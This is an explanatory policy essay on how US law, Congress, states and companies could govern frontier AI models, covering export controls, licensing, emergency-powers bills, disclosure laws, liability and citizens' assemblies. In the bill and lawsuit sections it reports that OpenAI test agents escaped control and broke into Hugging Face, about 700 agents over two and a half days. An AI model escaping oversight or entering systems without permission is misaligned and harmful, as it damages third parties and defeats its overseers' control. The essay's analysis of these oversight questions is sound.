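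Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible for a model's weights, which are technology that someone could send abroad. He is less sure it applies to people who use the model over the internet while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export rules haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

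A government request is harder to challenge in court than an order. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, they issued no formal decision that it could challenge. OpenAI could have argued coercion, since the Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't threaten private companies to suppress views they dislike. But a dispute about a model's hacking skill may not involve anyone's views, and OpenAI would have had to be willing to sue.

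Companies that sue can win, but negotiating can be faster. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. That litigation was still going on in August, whereas Anthropic got Fable 5 back in 19 days by negotiating. Companies have good reason to settle when their newest models will be out of date within months.

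#### Could a licensing law survive?

Congress could replace the current arrangement with an open licensing law, but developers might challenge that too. They could argue that a licence is a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints.

Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein objected to needing an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that his code was a form of speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think courts would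 probably uphold a licensing scheme with proper procedural safeguards, even if it restricted some speech. Both favour restricting dangerous models, so they may be a little optimistic about how courts would rule.

The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and justify any refusal, and a court had to be able to review the decision promptly. A classified threshold with no appeal would fall well short of these requirements. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a government might begin by requiring protections against cyber weapons, and that a later administration might demand that a model stop disagreeing with federal policy. A law that let testers check only for dangers it named would make such a demand harder to impose.

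The administrative-law objections are simpler. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to base a licensing system on an old statute could lose in court on that ground alone. Agencies also have to publish most new rules in draft and consider comments, which can take longer than a company needs to produce its next model. Mark and Scher see these constraints as a bigger obstacle to licensing than free-speech objections. Congress could address both constraints by clearly granting the power to license and allowing a faster procedure for updating technical thresholds.

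### Can Congress question and overrule?

Congressional committees can demand documents and make officials testify, in closed session if the material is classified. Elected members could then examine the secret benchmark without publishing it. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the export controls and the restricted release of GPT-5.6.

Hearings are more likely after November's elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would print. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. If six committees each question a different official, each official can plausibly say that someone else made the decision.

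Senators could also repeat their mistake of 2023, when they held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate published no full record and that the resulting report dealt mainly with funding. Closed meetings are easier to justify for discussing an unpatched flaw than for hearing a chief executive's views on what the law should be.

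A hearing can embarrass an official without reversing a decision, but the Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override restrictions on a model. This would be difficult because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a bill that goes to the president, and a president who supported the restriction could veto it. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

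An expiry date works much better, because officials have to act to keep a restriction in place. If an emergency order lapsed after 30 days unless Congress extended it, a president would need a majority in each chamber to keep a model offline, instead of a third of one chamber to protect a veto. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal use a similar idea in their bill on advanced AI, which would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers but require Congress to approve it before it took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But Congress may be too slow or too divided to renew an emergency order that is needed.

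### Two bills on emergency powers

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July, soon after OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face.

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Who could restrict a model | The commerce secretary | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
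| What developers would have to do | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review | Keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and report incidents within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Committee in late November | Energy and Commerce | Homeland Security |

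The Frontier Act would provide more of the chain of accountability. The secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could then request a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order. If this had been the law in June, Anthropic could have made the government defend its evidence in front of someone else.

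The bill may also have a loophole. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could perhaps cite another reason, such as ordinary national security, and go back to export controls. The patient would have no part in the hearing, and an official who wrongly left a dangerous model available wouldn't have to justify that decision to anyone.

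The bill's standard depends heavily on the word "catastrophic". *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), an earlier and much longer proposal, defined acceptable precautions partly by a model's anticipated benefits. Somebody would still have to decide how much benefit to one group justifies a loss to another. Limits set by an assembly could supply that number if Congress told officials to use them.

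The Kill Switch Act would miss some important cases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face break-in that inspired the bill began inside a test. The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue threshold to each model separately, a model that had been out for only three days, as Fable 5 had in June, wouldn't qualify. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a kill switch won't solve the problem of unpredictable agents as simply as its supporters hope.

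Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless members pass them first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Lieu also wants a vote before January, when he will join the House Democratic leadership, which should help if he has to reintroduce the bill. But Congress's record isn't encouraging. As of August, the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was one against publishing sexual images without consent.

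A president who opposes binding rules can also veto them. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that wants strong AI rules, suggests starting with measures that might win the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto. These include whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and perhaps kill switches. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower proposal of that kind, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to De Mooy. Congress would then at least know of specific incidents to ask about.

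### What companies have to disclose

American states and the EU have moved faster than Congress. Their laws mostly strengthen the record.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | AI Act, with stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Under the voluntary code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cyber breach |
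| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under California's law, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't, which makes the framework enforceable. But the company writes the framework itself, and could make it so vague that it is hard to break.

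The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The wave of hospital shutdowns in the earlier example of the 90-day delay would cost $200 million, so it wouldn't qualify unless it killed or seriously injured more than 50 patients. The public won't see individual incident reports, because the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

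Companies sometimes fight disclosure requirements. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that it would destroy trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Incident reports would usually reveal less of commercial value than descriptions of training data, so that argument against requiring them should be weaker.

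A bigger threat to the state laws may come from Congress. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from imposing their own new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among those the act would displace. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws, but the new bill text hasn't appeared.

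#### People who know about a violation

A disclosure law works only if someone can tell when a company has left something out, and that person often works there. California's law forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer in another department who saw that a test had been cancelled, might not be protected. Since August, the EU's wider whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

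The sponsors of the Frontier Act dropped the whistleblower section of their June draft. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the section would have covered the whole industry and barred companies from making employees sign away their rights. The new bill does include a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An employee could use it, but would have little protection if the employer found out. Restoring the old section would take little effort and would strengthen nearly every other part of the bill.

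### Who pays when a model does harm?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its conduct before and after the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days.

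Bonta argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also calls the testing a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A judge may therefore have to weigh the risks to the public against a model's benefits, a judgement that officials and companies have so far mostly made in private.

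OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company cites the technical and independent reports it has published since July and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. The 80 known incidents Bonta refers to are cases OpenAI itself reported of losing control of agents during testing, and many may have harmed no one else. If companies think that honest reports only help the people suing them, they may report less, so a court should count prompt reporting in a company's favour.

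The fines could be tiny. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The fine would be much higher if the court counted every person affected. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. That order would matter more than the fine, because OpenAI would have to obey it while building its next model.

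Alabama also issued a subpoena in August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The officials pursuing the company come from both parties, which makes the investigations harder to dismiss as partisan.

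A patient would have a much harder case to prove than a state would. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a clinic and a woman's treatment comes too late. She would generally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The developer could blame the criminal, the software maker and the clinic, which hadn't installed a patch. The criminal might also have used another company's model, and she has no access to the logs she would need to find out. Congress could help by requiring developers to keep such logs and give them to a court.

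Liability also works only up to the value of a company's assets and insurance. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that catastrophic harm can't be paid for afterwards, so governments need licensing and testing beforehand. That is a good reason not to rely on liability alone. But a large developer could pay for the damage from a week of closed clinics, and the prospect of paying would make it consider some of other people's losses when deciding when to release.

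### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators had whatever access they could negotiate with a company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

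In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could be reasonable while engineers fix a safeguard that attackers could get round. But it could also mean that a report comes out after the model goes on sale, when it would be much less useful to officials deciding on the release.

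These arrangements improve the record, because an evaluator inside a company can see failed tests that never reach a public report. They can also cover what happens before release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must address risky non-public uses as well as public releases. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a company's own testing.

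The comparison with banks is incomplete, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic could decline to renew its access. A law could guarantee evaluators access, require that a regulator get an unredacted copy of each report, and limit any delay to, say, 30 days. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, supports the Obernolte-Trahan proposal's version of such a law, in which government-licensed verifiers would report at least twice a year and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that the verifiers found too dangerous.

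### Laws the companies asked for

Both companies say they want binding rules. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and letting the government stop risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

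OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called in September for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary hostile to the companies' campaign. A month later Sam Altman told Politico that he favoured a lighter touch and that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Altman was speaking for everyone else about how much risk to accept. Most people would accept some bad things for large enough benefits, but they might disagree with him about which ones or how many.

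Critics call such proposals *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reported that Sacks applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan. Malone News compares the companies to Chicago's big meatpackers, who accepted federal inspection in 1906 but got taxpayers to pay for it, while smaller rivals struggled with compliance costs. Trump was suspicious for a different reason, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

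Fixed costs do favour large companies. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small developers, as the Kill Switch Act and California's law partly do, removes much of this disadvantage, though an exempt company could still build a dangerous model.

The content of a proposal is better evidence of regulatory capture than the identity of its author. A rule that requires a licence from a board of existing companies should worry people. A waiting period that delays Anthropic's own next model is less suspect because it works against Anthropic's interests, though it might still protect the company's lead if competitors had to wait too. Congress could reduce that danger by letting an independent agency set the details and publish all of the companies' drafting suggestions.

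Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something closer to self-regulation, a watchdog modelled on Finra, which polices American stockbrokers. The administration was considering a similar body in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The industry pays for Finra, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and gives it its authority. An AI version would need an equally strong public supervisor, and no existing agency has that role. Altman and Musk praised the idea, which is a reason to look closely at who would choose the watchdog's board.

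### What happens to an assembly's recommendations?

France and Ireland have both given citizens' assemblies unusually prominent roles, with very different results.

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that proposals from the Citizens' Convention for Climate would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals the following June. Macron rejected three immediately, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. The members proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding the climate to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

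When the members met again in early 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The convention did influence an important law, and an elected parliament was entitled to disagree with it. Macron's mistake was promising something he couldn't deliver alone. People still argue about how many proposals France adopted, mainly because they disagree about whether weakened proposals count.

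Ireland put recommendations from two assemblies to referendums, whose results politicians couldn't quietly dilute. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's report in public, and 66% of voters backed repeal in 2018. The wider public had the final say both times, which largely answers the objection that nobody elected the assembly.

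Ireland's record is less impressive apart from those two votes. The government promised to respond to each of the first convention's reports within four months but missed the deadline on several. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality. The government had softened the assembly's wording on the state's duty to support carers, so the defeat doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the original recommendation.

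Requiring decision-makers to respond to the public's recommendations is more realistic than holding referendums. The public can't vote on each frontier model separately, and the United States has no national referendums. The German-speaking community of Belgium created a duty to respond in 2019, when it set up a permanent citizens' council. Its parliament has to discuss a citizens' assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

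Congress could require the commerce secretary to answer each of an assembly's recommendations on AI cyber risk within 60 days, stating whether the department accepts, changes or rejects it. If the assembly asked for the yearly chance of hospital shutdowns to be at most 1 in 50 and the department chose a limit of 1 in 20, the secretary would have to give both numbers and explain the difference. A year later, the assembly's members would meet again to compare the answer with what officials had done. Money for this meeting would be set aside in advance so that the department couldn't cancel it.

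The duty would have to be in a statute, because the assembly couldn't enforce it under an executive order with a clause like section 5(c). The statute would also need to name someone who could go to court if the 60 days passed without a reply. Judges are generally willing to order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires by a specific date. They could order the secretary to reply without dictating the decision, so elected officials would still make the decision and have to defend it in public.

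A secretary could still send a short, evasive reply on the 59th day. Congress could discourage this by keeping the assembly's old limit in force until the department gave proper reasons for changing it. An official who wanted to accept more risk on the public's behalf would then have an incentive to justify the change.

Companies could accept a similar duty by contract or public promise, though the commitment would have to be firmer than OpenAI's 2023 promise to consider the public's priorities and respond. If a developer promised to follow an assembly's limit and then misled people about whether it had, a state attorney general could try to use the same consumer law that Bonta has used against OpenAI.
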